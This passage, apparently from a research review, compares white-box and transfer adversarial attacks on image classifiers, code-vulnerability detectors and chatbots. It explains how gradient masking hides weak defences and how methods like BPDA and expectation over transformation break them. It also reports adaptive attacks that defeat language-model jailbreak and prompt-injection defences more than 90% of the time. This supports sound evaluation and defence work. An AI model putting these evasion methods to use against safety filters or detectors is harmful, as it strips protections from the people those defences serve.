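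An owner can't rely on the 62% figure for other attacks. Mądry and colleagues also tried a 30-step attack that maximises a different loss function. It left 46.8% accuracy with the victim's own gradients and 78.7% with the copy's, so the transfer attack caused only 21% of the white-box accuracy loss. Compared with the seven-step attack, accuracy was 3.2 points lower in the white-box case and 14.5 points higher in the transfer case. A transfer attacker would have to train more copies to discover a bad choice of algorithm, which an attacker with the weights would notice at once.

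The share also depends on how robust the victim is. It was 94% between two undefended copies of the narrower network, 67% between two adversarially trained copies of it, and 62% between two adversarially trained copies of the wide network. In a related experiment on MNIST, the gradients of two copies agreed much less after training on one-step adversarial examples than after ordinary training. With the adversarial training, the second copy's loss also began to rise later and rose less as the researchers moved an image towards its altered version. A robust victim therefore limits the white-box attacker and makes the copy less useful. This is encouraging for defenders because the researchers chose copies of the same design as the likely worst case for transfer.

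The MNIST results include one small reversal, in which the transfer attack did slightly better than the white-box attack. The robust digit classifier was 98.8% accurate on unaltered images. A one-step attack computed on a network with a different architecture reduced its accuracy to 95.4%, while the same attack using the classifier's own gradient reduced it to 95.6%. The difference is about 20 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, too few to show that the other network's gradients were better. (Larger reversals usually mean that the white-box attack is using the gradients poorly.) With 40 steps, the white-box attack was stronger again, reducing accuracy to 93.2%, compared with 96.4% for the attack computed on the other architecture.

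When the researchers went from 40 steps to 100 steps with 20 restarts on the same digit classifier, the white-box attack lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 points, to 89.3%. The attack from an independently trained copy lowered it by only a further 0.3 points, to 95.7%. In the second attack, the extra search finds better maxima of the copy's loss, which the victim may not share. A test with few steps will therefore tend to understate the advantage of having the weights.

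### Can an attacker predict whether one image will work?

An average of 62% is more useful to someone who sends thousands of altered images than to someone with a single chance. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the example of a person who hopes to pass an airport's face recognition system unidentified. They argue that such a person wouldn't go ahead even with an 80% chance of success, and that research on average transfer rates has exaggerated the threat by ignoring the consequences of a failed attack.

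One experiment gave the attacker the victim's architecture, training algorithm and training set, but not its weights. It used one surrogate and 100 victims trained on MNIST, which differed only in their random initial weights. The attacker used the surrogate to make 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digits, and tried all 100,000 on every victim. On average, an example fooled 8% of the victims and led 2% to give the same wrong label as the surrogate. When the experiment was repeated on CIFAR-10 with 100 photographs and a larger type of network, the averages rose to 36% and 23%.

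On MNIST, how well an adversarial example transferred depended mostly on the digit image it was made from. Transfer rates for examples made from the same image had a typical standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with 18 points across all examples. A few images produced examples that fooled most victims, but most produced examples that fooled hardly any. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 19 points within a photograph and 45 overall, so the particular change made to the image mattered more than on MNIST. In both experiments, examples that fooled every victim were extremely rare.

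In a further experiment, Katzir and Elovici trained two surrogates in the same way on CIFAR-10 and made matching sets of examples on both. In 80% of trials, the two surrogates' examples either both fooled the victim or both failed. But many examples never fooled any victim, which inflated the agreement. Without them, it fell to 27%. Katzir and Elovici conclude that it is "practically impossible" to predict whether a given example will fool a given victim without knowing the victim's parameters.

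This conclusion is too strong for the attacker they describe. Someone who knows everything except the weights can test an example on copies, as in Ge and colleagues' procedure. If it fools 80 of 100 copies, it should fool the victim about 80% of the time, because the victim is one more network from the same training process. The attacker can also make examples from many images and send only the most promising. The drop to 27% also overstates the difficulty, because correctly predicting that an example will fail is useful to the attacker too. The experiments do support the claim that a transfer attacker can estimate the odds but will rarely be close to certain, whereas an attacker with the weights can run the model to see whether the example works.

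The low average rates also depend on how the researchers made their examples. They used a method that moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves each image very close to it. The smallest changes found in 2013 left images similarly close to the boundary, and those images transferred between digit networks at similarly low rates. An attacker who changed each image as much as the perturbation budget allowed would probably have done better. Katzir and Elovici report that earlier studies had typically found transfer rates of 30% to 70%.

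Their final experiment removed more of the attacker's knowledge. The researchers tested the MNIST examples on 100 random forests instead of neural networks, and the average success rate rose from 8% to 74%. Random forests had also been easy to fool in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiments. An example's success rate on the forests had a correlation of only 0.24 with its success rate on the neural networks. An attacker who didn't know the victim was a forest, and tested examples on neural networks, would have learned little about which ones would fool it and greatly underestimated the chance of success.

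### Robust models as surrogates

In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, the adversarially trained copy was a far better surrogate than the ordinary one against an adversarially trained victim. *Defense That Attacks* tested whether this holds across many designs of image classifier. It used eight small surrogates and sixteen larger victims, half of them with ordinary training and half with adversarial training. The models included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The experiment used each surrogate to alter 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16 brightness levels.

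| Average accuracy | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Attacks from ordinary surrogates | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Attacks from robust surrogates | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Robust surrogates produced more effective attacks than ordinary ones against both kinds of victim, but the difference was much larger against robust victims. Attacks from ordinary surrogates lowered the robust victims' accuracy by about 16 points, while attacks from robust surrogates lowered it by about 51. The paper stresses that robust victims were less accurate than ordinary victims under attacks from robust surrogates. Part of that gap existed before the attacks, because the robust victims were 14 points less accurate on unaltered images. Both kinds of victim lost almost the same number of points, but the robust victims lost a larger share of the images they had classified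 correctly, at about 80% compared with 66%.

The proposed explanation is that adversarial training teaches different models to rely on the same visible parts of an object, so an attack that disrupts those parts should transfer well. The evidence comes from estimates of how much each pixel contributes to a classification. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust version of one network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. A few such pictures illustrate the idea but don't rule out other explanations, such as smoother gradients in the surrogate.

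Knowledge of the architecture also mattered, especially among ordinary models. Attacks from a small DenseNet cut a larger DenseNet's accuracy from 74.8% to 8.45%, but cut a vision transformer's only from 83.8% to 53.05%. Attacks from robust surrogates depended less on matching the victim's architecture. Those from the robust version of the small DenseNet left the ordinary transformer with 34.6% accuracy and the robust transformer with 21.5%.

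These results show which surrogates to prefer, but they don't directly measure how much an attacker loses without the weights, because the paper tested white-box attacks only with budgets of up to 5 levels. The robust version of the larger DenseNet allows a rough comparison. A white-box PGD attack with a budget of 5 reduced its accuracy to 9.71%, and a transfer attack from the robust smaller DenseNet reduced it to 6.85% with a budget of 16. The transfer attack used a budget about three times as large for a somewhat greater effect. This ratio is only approximate because the two attacks used different algorithms and different numbers of images.

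*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared transfer attacks with a much stronger white-box test on ImageNet models, at a smaller budget of 4 levels. The white-box test was AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks for measuring robustness. It succeeded 43.84% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Ten transfer attacks computed on ordinary surrogates succeeded between 1.0% and 2.9% of the time against the same model. The best of them succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50, so the attack itself worked. Testing the robust model only with these transfer attacks would have missed over 90% of AutoAttack's successes.

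A better surrogate closed part of the gap. White-box AutoAttack succeeded 25.98% of the time against the strongest single model in the comparison, a large transformer. One transfer attack against the same model succeeded 0.53% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 8.16% with a robust one. Changing only the surrogate raised the transfer attack's success rate from 2% to 31% of the white-box rate.

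Against undefended victims, however, Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates lowered attack success rates by an average of 35 percentage points. The attack that had gained from a robust surrogate against the large transformer fell from 49.36% to 17.95% when it used one against an undefended ResNet-50. This conflicts with *Defense That Attacks*, where robust surrogates had a slight advantage against ordinary victims. The likely reason is the difference in budgets and training. *Defense That Attacks* trained its surrogates against changes of only 2 levels and then allowed attacks of 16, so the attacker could easily overcome the surrogate's defenses. At 4 levels, a strongly robust surrogate resists most of the changes the attacker can make. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had also found that only mild adversarial training improves a surrogate.

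Transfer attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order, making a defence look stronger than one that is harder to beat with access to the weights. Djilani and colleagues tested nine defences and found that AutoAttack had its lowest success rate, 25.48%, against a model that blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. Yet several transfer attacks succeeded more often against this model than against simple adversarially trained models that AutoAttack beat more than 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that the ordinary network inside the blend resembles the attacker's ordinary surrogates.

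### Detectors of insecure code

The gap between transfer and white-box attacks can be just as large for language models. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) tested language models that read source code and flag security flaws. The test set was 5,000 C and C++ functions with known flaws, and the attacks used five types of edit designed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. An attack succeeded if a detector correctly flagged the original function but classified the edited version as harmless.

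For one type of edit, attacks optimised on a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded 26.94% of the time against a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. Attacks optimised on the larger model itself succeeded 92.60% of the time. Attacks transferred less often from much smaller surrogates in the same family, with rates of only 6% to 7% for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

That is the clearest case for the weights in the study, and the other results are mixed.

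| Detector | Success by transfer | Success when optimised on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| CodeAstra, same type of edit | 4.72% | 85.41% |
| CodeAstra, another type | 42.59% | 16.62% |
| StarCoder2, a third type | 4.00% | 69.59% |
| Llama 3.1, same type as the 32-billion-parameter test | 34.66% | 43.49% |
| Llama 3.1, a fourth type | 96.33% | 65.46% |

The apparent gain on Llama 3.1, from 34.66% to 43.49%, could be chance. When the researchers repeated the victim-optimised attack on this model with different random choices, its success rate averaged 31.1%, with a spread of 11.3 points. On CodeAstra the repeated attacks averaged 80.7%, with a spread of 9.1 points, so the increase from 4.72% is reliable. The main comparison, 26.94% against 92.60%, comes from single runs, but the difference is far larger than any spread they measured.

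The cases where transfer did better are consistent with the inclusion argument, because an attacker with CodeAstra's weights could also have used the transfer attack. Sun and colleagues think the search on CodeAstra itself got stuck in poor solutions. Each attack also applied the same optimised change to every function, whereas an attacker with the weights could have optimised a separate change for each. Even the 92.60% may therefore be below the true white-box limit.

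The weights mattered much less to an attacker who could try all five types of edit. At least one type worked on 87.72% of the functions that StarCoder2 had flagged when the attacks were transferred, compared with 90.39% when they were optimised on StarCoder2 itself. The figures were 95.00% and 99.88% for CodeAstra, and 99.68% and 99.87% for Llama 3.1. The weights can determine whether a particular edit works but still add little if the attacker can try several others. This assumes that a failed attempt has little consequence, which may be true for a programmer who can resubmit code to an automatic check, but not for the traveller at the airport.

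Text optimised with the surrogate's gradients, without access to the victim's weights, succeeded 91.5% of the time. Random text of the same length and in the same position succeeded 13.2% of the time.

### What predicts transfer between chatbots

An attacker would like to know in advance which adversarial texts will carry over from one chatbot or request to another. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, using four openly available models and 100 harmful requests. They produced 10,000 adversarial texts for each model and recorded which ones made it comply with a request it would otherwise have refused.

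Texts optimised on a version of Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better against a version of Qwen 2.5 than texts optimised on Qwen worked against Llama. Demontis and colleagues had seen a similar imbalance between digit classifiers. Within a single model, some texts failed on the request they had been optimised for but succeeded on others.

Ball and colleagues found that the similarity in meaning between two requests had a real but very small effect on how well a text carried over from one to the other. It explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success within any of the four models. Three measures of the model's internal activity together explained between 19% and 69%, depending on the model. In three of the four models, the most informative measure was how far a text shifted the internal activity away from the pattern associated with refusing.

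These measures are of limited help to an outsider, because computing them for the victim requires access to its internal activity. The outsider can compute them on a surrogate, but the evidence that they predict transfer comes mostly from texts reused on the same model. For texts transferred from Llama to Qwen, the measures explained 35% of the variation. From Qwen to Llama, they explained 4%, and none had a statistically significant effect, probably because so few of those texts worked on Llama.

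## Re-evaluated defences: when the white-box attack does worse

The best white-box attack is always at least as strong as the best transfer attack. Yet researchers testing defended models have often found that examples computed on another model fool the victim more often than examples computed with the victim's own gradients. When that happens, the white-box attack they ran was not the best one available.

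The usual cause is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients don't lead to them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, use the term for techniques that leave a model without useful gradients, and warn that an attacker can find the model's sensitive directions by other means.

### A classifier that rounds its input

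The earlier linear classifier for 784-pixel digit images, whose weights are all 0.05 or −0.05, gives one "3" a score of −2. A positive score would mean "7". An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 could raise the score by 3.92 by following the gradient. Suppose the owner now adds a defence that rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before classification.

A pixel with a brightness of 0.52 now counts as 0.5. If the attacker brightens it to 0.521, it still counts as 0.5 and the score doesn't change, so the gradient entry for that pixel is zero. The same is true of every other pixel, except one exactly on a boundary such as 0.55, where the score jumps and has no gradient. Without a gradient sign to set the direction of its steps, PGD stays at its starting point, however large the budget.

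An attacker whose surrogate doesn't round its input gets a usable gradient, which is 0.05 or −0.05 at every pixel. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score. The pixel at 0.52 goes to 0.62, which the defence rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5. Every pixel has still moved by 0.1 after rounding, so the score rises by the full 3.92, to 1.92, and the classifier labels the image a "7". (As before, the example ignores the limits of the brightness scale.) The defence doesn't weaken this attack at all, although a test with PGD would have given it a perfect result.

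Coarser rounding can give real protection. If the defence turned every pixel pure black or pure white, a change of 0.1 could flip only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6, and images of digits have few of those. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that on MNIST this step makes a network about as robust as adversarial training does. Both kinds of rounding produce a zero gradient, so an owner can't tell from a failed gradient attack which kind they have.

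### Early cases

Papernot and colleagues designed their attack for an outsider who sees only the victim's labels. The attacker collects a small set of images, labels them by querying the victim, and trains a surrogate on the results. The attacker then shifts each image slightly in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest, queries the victim for labels for the shifted images, and trains the surrogate again. After several rounds, the surrogate's decision boundaries resemble the victim's. The surrogate has its own gradients, and a defence that spoils the victim's gradients does not affect them.

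They tested this on digit classifiers they had trained on one-step adversarial examples, and compared it with a one-step attack that used the victim's own gradient.

| Budget in training | Budget in the attack | Success with the victim's gradient | Success through the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

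For the victim trained with the smaller budget, the surrogate's gradient was up to four times as effective as the victim's own. For the victim trained with the larger budget, both attacks failed at 0.3, and the victim's gradient worked better at 0.4. Papernot and colleagues conclude that training against very small changes masks the gradient, while training against larger ones also blocks the transfer attack. But all these attacks took a single step, and the low figures in the third column show that one step along the victim's gradient works poorly on these networks. An attack that took more steps using the same weights might have done much better.

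They found the same pattern with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another. At every setting they tried, the one-step attack failed when it used the distilled network's own gradient but succeeded when it used a surrogate's. Their explanation is that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training images, while the surrogate's gradients are a normal size.

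Tramèr and colleagues explained how ordinary adversarial training can unintentionally produce masking. Training lowers the network's loss on the examples that the attack produces. If the attack takes only one step, the loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because its loss surface bends around each training image so that the gradient points in a harmless direction. The second had happened in Inception v3, a photograph classifier that other researchers had trained on one-step examples. Its error rates with a budget of 16 brightness levels were as follows.

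| Attack on the defended network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| One step along its own gradient | 26.6% |
| One step transferred from an undefended Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two steps along its own gradient | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one step along its own gradient | 64.8% |

The transferred attack added about 14 percentage points to the error rate, while the one-step white-box attack added fewer than 5. But when the white-box attacker first used half the budget to move the image in a random direction, the attack added about 43 points. The random step moved the image out of the distorted region to a point where the gradient was informative again. It also worked better than a first step along the gradient, so the network's gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction.

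The defended network still had a gradient, with an average length of 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the undefended network, but it was misleading. The cosine between the changes produced by one-step and multi-step attacks had fallen from 0.13 to 0.02. Examples computed on the defended network were also weaker than usual against undefended networks, which fits the explanation that training had degraded the attack itself.

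As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the training examples come from other, fixed models, so the network being trained can't weaken them by distorting its own gradient. For a larger classifier, Inception ResNet v2, this cut the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, compared with about 20% on unaltered images. The model came first out of 70 in the opening round of a 2017 competition where attackers could neither see nor query the defences. The method did not stop white-box attackers who took several steps or began with a random one, and error rates under these attacks stayed close to those for standard one-step adversarial training. Its success in the competition was therefore little evidence that it would resist an attacker with the weights.

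### Seven of nine defences

The best-known study of masking is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It examines nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers all claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking that results from how a defence is built, as with the rounding step. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, using the threat model each defence's developers had chosen.

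| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

Another defeated method randomly switches off parts of the network, and its accuracy also fell to 0%. The sixth was a statistical test for spotting adversarial examples, though its developers had not meant it as a defence. It classified 97% of the new adversarial examples as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

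Athalye and colleagues could not improve on the developers' own attack results for the remaining two defences, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it. The first kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the second kept 15% under about half the perturbation budget. Both had made more modest claims than several of the defences that were broken.

### Recovering a useful gradient

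Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three kinds and give a way round each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some component of the defence has jumps or is numerically unstable. Write the defended system as f(g(x)), where g is the rounding step and f the classifier. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the slope of g multiplied by the gradient of f, and the slope of g is zero. But g(x) is always close to x, so over any distance larger than one rounding step, g behaves like a function with a slope of 1. The attacker runs the image forward through the real system, rounding included, and uses a slope of 1 for g on the way back:

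∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, taken at the point g(x).

In the example with 784 pixels, this gives back the weights exactly. If g turns the image into something quite different, the attacker can replace g on the backward pass with any smooth function that resembles it. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack tends to need more steps. The forward pass has to use the real g, because using the smooth version in both passes worked far less well on one defence and not at all on another.

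One such defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, which should have alerted them that their white-box attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues' attack lowered it to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had made the network less robust because the attack used to generate its training examples was too weak.

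Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they process an image. The attacker can't know the next choice, but can aim at the average over all of them. If t is a random transformation, such as a resizing, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k)·(∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₖ(x))).

Averaging the gradient over many random samples is called expectation over transformation. If the true slope for one pixel is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, a single sample has the right sign only 63% of the time. The average of 10 samples has the right sign 85% of the time, and the average of 100 samples is right more than 99.9% of the time.

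The developers of random resizing had tested an attack on a small set of fixed patterns and thought that attacking a larger set was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new patterns at each step of the attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the same image wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to zero. Keeping the random choice secret did not protect this classifier, because one altered image worked against practically every possible choice.

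Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation many times, for example to clean up an image gradually. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by a factor at each repetition. Over 100 repetitions, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.003% of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it nearly 14,000 times. The attacker can avoid the repeated computation by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged. If g is that computation and f is the classifier, the attacker writes x = h(z), with h chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and follows the gradient with respect to z through f and h only.

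Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partly broken, replaces each digit image with the closest image that a trained generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's own output for images that looked like the original digit but fooled the classifier. They always found one, with changes about 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have passed these images on unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, so it altered them and the attack failed. A second attack, which used an approximate gradient for the replacement step, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 55%.

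### Warning signs

Some results should make an evaluator suspect masking before anyone has found a better attack. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the change fails on some images;
- random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
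- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Each result on the list is impossible if the white-box attack is working as well as it can. The paper acknowledges that the list may not catch every case. In particular, a transfer attack that does worse than the white-box attack doesn't show that the white-box attack is at its strongest, since the surrogate may be a poor one.

Developers can also misread the signs of a masked gradient. One team reported that their defence, which combines many small classifiers through an error-correcting code, kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.5. Accuracy fell as the budget grew, and they took this as proof that they had not masked the gradient. But a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image plain grey, which limits any classifier to about 10% accuracy at most on ten equally common classes. The misleading result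 came from a sequence of functions at the defence's output that computers can't evaluate accurately.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences. By then almost every developer tested against adaptive attacks, which hardly anyone had done in 2017. All 13 defences still proved weaker than their developers had reported. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with existing techniques, and blame the overestimates on how researchers chose and tuned their attacks.

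| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' test | Accuracy in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, which blends in other images | about 57% | 43.9% |

The k-Winners-Take-All defence is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off at once. The loss then consists of small plateaus separated by jumps, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. The defence's developers relied on transfer attacks to show that it also resisted attackers without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues instead smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. Adversarial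 training combined with the defence did worse than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding.

They add that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they typically can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. If a developer claims 50%, the failure of transfer attacks is very weak evidence for that claim.

A white-box attack may also do badly if it runs for too few steps. The networks trained to differ had usable gradients and no masking mechanism that Tramèr and colleagues could identify, but the developers had run their attacks for only ten steps. A larger step size cut the accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating it three times from different starting points cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original,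 fooled the networks on the remaining images.

Several of the 13 defences used randomness, and their developers had handled it in ways that made the defences look stronger than they were. For mixup inference, the developers computed several adversarial examples with a weak attack and averaged those, when they should have averaged the gradients at each step. With that corrected, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the network's 42.5% without the defence. Another defence adds noise to an image and raises an alarm if the classifier's scores change too much. Its developers did average over the noise, but their attack also drove the classifier's confidence far above normal, which made it detectable. Tramèr and colleagues aimed instead for the scores of an ordinary image from another class. Their examples always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them, although it had reportedly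 caught 71.4% of attacks before.

One defence, a classifier based on a generative model, mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, with different errors on each run. Because of this randomness, an attacker could submit the same unaltered image until the classifier mislabelled it. At a 5% error rate, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of success.

### A surrogate for an attacker who has the weights

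These results explain why even a fully informed attacker may prefer to compute an attack on a smoother model. Tramèr and colleagues note that transfer is usually weak but can be strong when the attacker can build an almost identical version of the victim that is easier to attack.

Someone with the weights is in the best position to build a surrogate. In the rounding example, the attacker deletes the rounding step and keeps everything else, including the victim's weights, so the surrogate's gradient points in exactly the direction the attacker needs. An outsider who trains a surrogate from scratch may do far worse. An attack through a surrogate can thus depend on knowing the victim's weights, and its success doesn't mean that an outsider could have done the same.

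Black-box attackers can use a version of this method. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes an attacker who sees the victim's raw scores but not its parameters or training data. The attacker trains a surrogate on randomly modified inputs, then uses the surrogate's gradients to attack defences that obfuscate their own gradients. Earlier work had shown that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no useful gradient, are vulnerable to adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of the same classifier.

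The problem reappeared after 2020 in defences that clean images with generative models. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 23 transfer attacks against nine defences, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. One defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps. Both the randomness and the length of this process could give an attacker trouble with its gradient. DiffPure's developers had claimed high white-box robustness, but Zhao and colleagues found it vulnerable to transferred examples. The tests allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, so the finding contradicts the developers' claim only if that claim covers changes of that size.

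Image defences have fared little better since. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the type of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Defences with a mathematical guarantee usually cover only changes too small for people to notice.

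### Defences for language models

Language-model defences have followed the same pattern as image defences. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 of them, and most of the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but many had tested against fixed collections of old attacks or had run a standard automated attack without adapting it to the defence.

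The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varied little between types of defence. Against two defences that add protective wording to the prompt, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four detectors that screen text for attacks failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. One defence depends on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

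Nasr and colleagues attacked defences with gradients, automated search, attackers that learn from feedback, and people. They consider gradient methods still unreliable for language models and generally recommend the others. Their figures allow only a narrow comparison. Against one defensive prompt, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the learned attacker 98%, so gradients can work well in a particular case. On a selected set of tasks and defences, search succeeded on 69% and people on 100%. The figure for people counts a success by any of the more than 500 participants in an online competition, so it doesn't mean that a typical person beats the search.

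If a black-box attack beats a gradient attack on an image classifier, the evaluator has good reason to suspect gradient masking. On a language model, the same result is unsurprising even without a defence, because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token.

### Counting the worst result for each input

Evaluators can't know in advance which attack will expose a weak defence, so they should run several, including black-box ones. Tramèr and colleagues gave this advice in 2017, after finding that one-step training looked safe only in the white-box test. The attacks should differ in kind, because PGD and its close relatives tend to fail together and running three of them adds little. A transfer attack, a query attack and an attack that starts from a distorted image can each succeed where PGD has no usable gradient.

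The evaluator then has to combine the results. Let r(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Many papers report the lowest average over the attacks:

minₐ meanₓ r(a, x).

Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the minimum for each image before averaging:

meanₓ minₐ r(a, x).

Robust accuracy against all the attacks combined can never be higher than robust accuracy against the strongest single attack, and it may be much lower. Suppose an evaluator has ten images. PGD breaks images 1 to 4, a transfer attack breaks images 4 to 7, and a query attack breaks images 7 to 9. The strongest single attack leaves 60% robust accuracy, but only image 10 survives all three attacks, so the combined robust accuracy is 10%.

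Averaging accuracy over attacks is even worse. The winner of the 2017 competition averaged 95.3% over all submitted attacks, but one of them cut its accuracy to 11.8%. Another entry, which added random changes to Tramèr and colleagues' model, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. The competition ranked entries by their average, but an owner who expected attackers to pick the best available method would have preferred this one.

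A classifier with a randomised defence can err by chance, so it will eventually mislabel an image if attacked enough times, even if the attacks do nothing. To avoid counting these errors as successful attacks, evaluators can run each adversarial example repeatedly and report how often it works, or require it to succeed every time, as Athalye and colleagues did.

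## Tests on closed commercial models: how far an outsider gets

Researchers who don't have a commercial model's weights can test transfer attacks on it, but not white-box attacks. They can compute adversarial images on a surrogate, send them to the commercial model and count how many fool it. A successful test shows that withholding the weights didn't prevent the attack, but not how much more damage someone with the weights could do.

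The test does give an upper limit on that extra damage. An attacker with the weights could run the same transfer attack, so having the weights can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points if the transfer rate is 80%, but by up to 95 if it is 5%. This limit applies only to the goal and perturbation budget in the test. Someone with the weights might also reach 80% with a much smaller change to each image, or know before sending an image whether it will work.

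### Digit classifiers at Amazon and Google

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked digit classifiers that they had trained themselves on Amazon's and Google's hosted machine-learning services, not finished commercial products. The attack used only the labels that the classifiers returned. After using 800 queries to train a logistic regression surrogate, they got Amazon's classifier to mislabel 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's to mislabel 88.94%.

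These conditions were easy for the attacker because the surrogate learned from the victim's own answers, on a task with ten classes and small grey images. Success also depends heavily on the type of model. In the paper's tests on local digit classifiers, logistic regression models trained on separate data mislabelled more than 94% of one another's adversarial examples. A deep network mislabelled between 0.82% and 38.27%, depending on which kind of model the examples came from. The 2016 rates therefore don't predict how often attacks would succeed against present services, which use large networks to interpret photographs and hold conversations.

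### Commercial photograph services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested four services that label customers' photographs. They combined nine attack algorithms with different surrogates and training methods, and altered 200 photographs with each of the 180 combinations.

It was hard to decide when an attack had succeeded, because these services return several labels from a large vocabulary, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" at 91.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Mao and colleagues matched the labels to their own categories by hand. They counted an error if no acceptable label scored above 50% at Google and Amazon, or above 10% at Baidu and Alibaba. A correct label that fell from 55% to 45% at Google would count as an error. The rates may also include photographs that a service would have mislabelled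 without any attack.

| Service | Average error rate, gradient-based attacks | Error rate, random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition (Amazon) | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4% | 25.4% |

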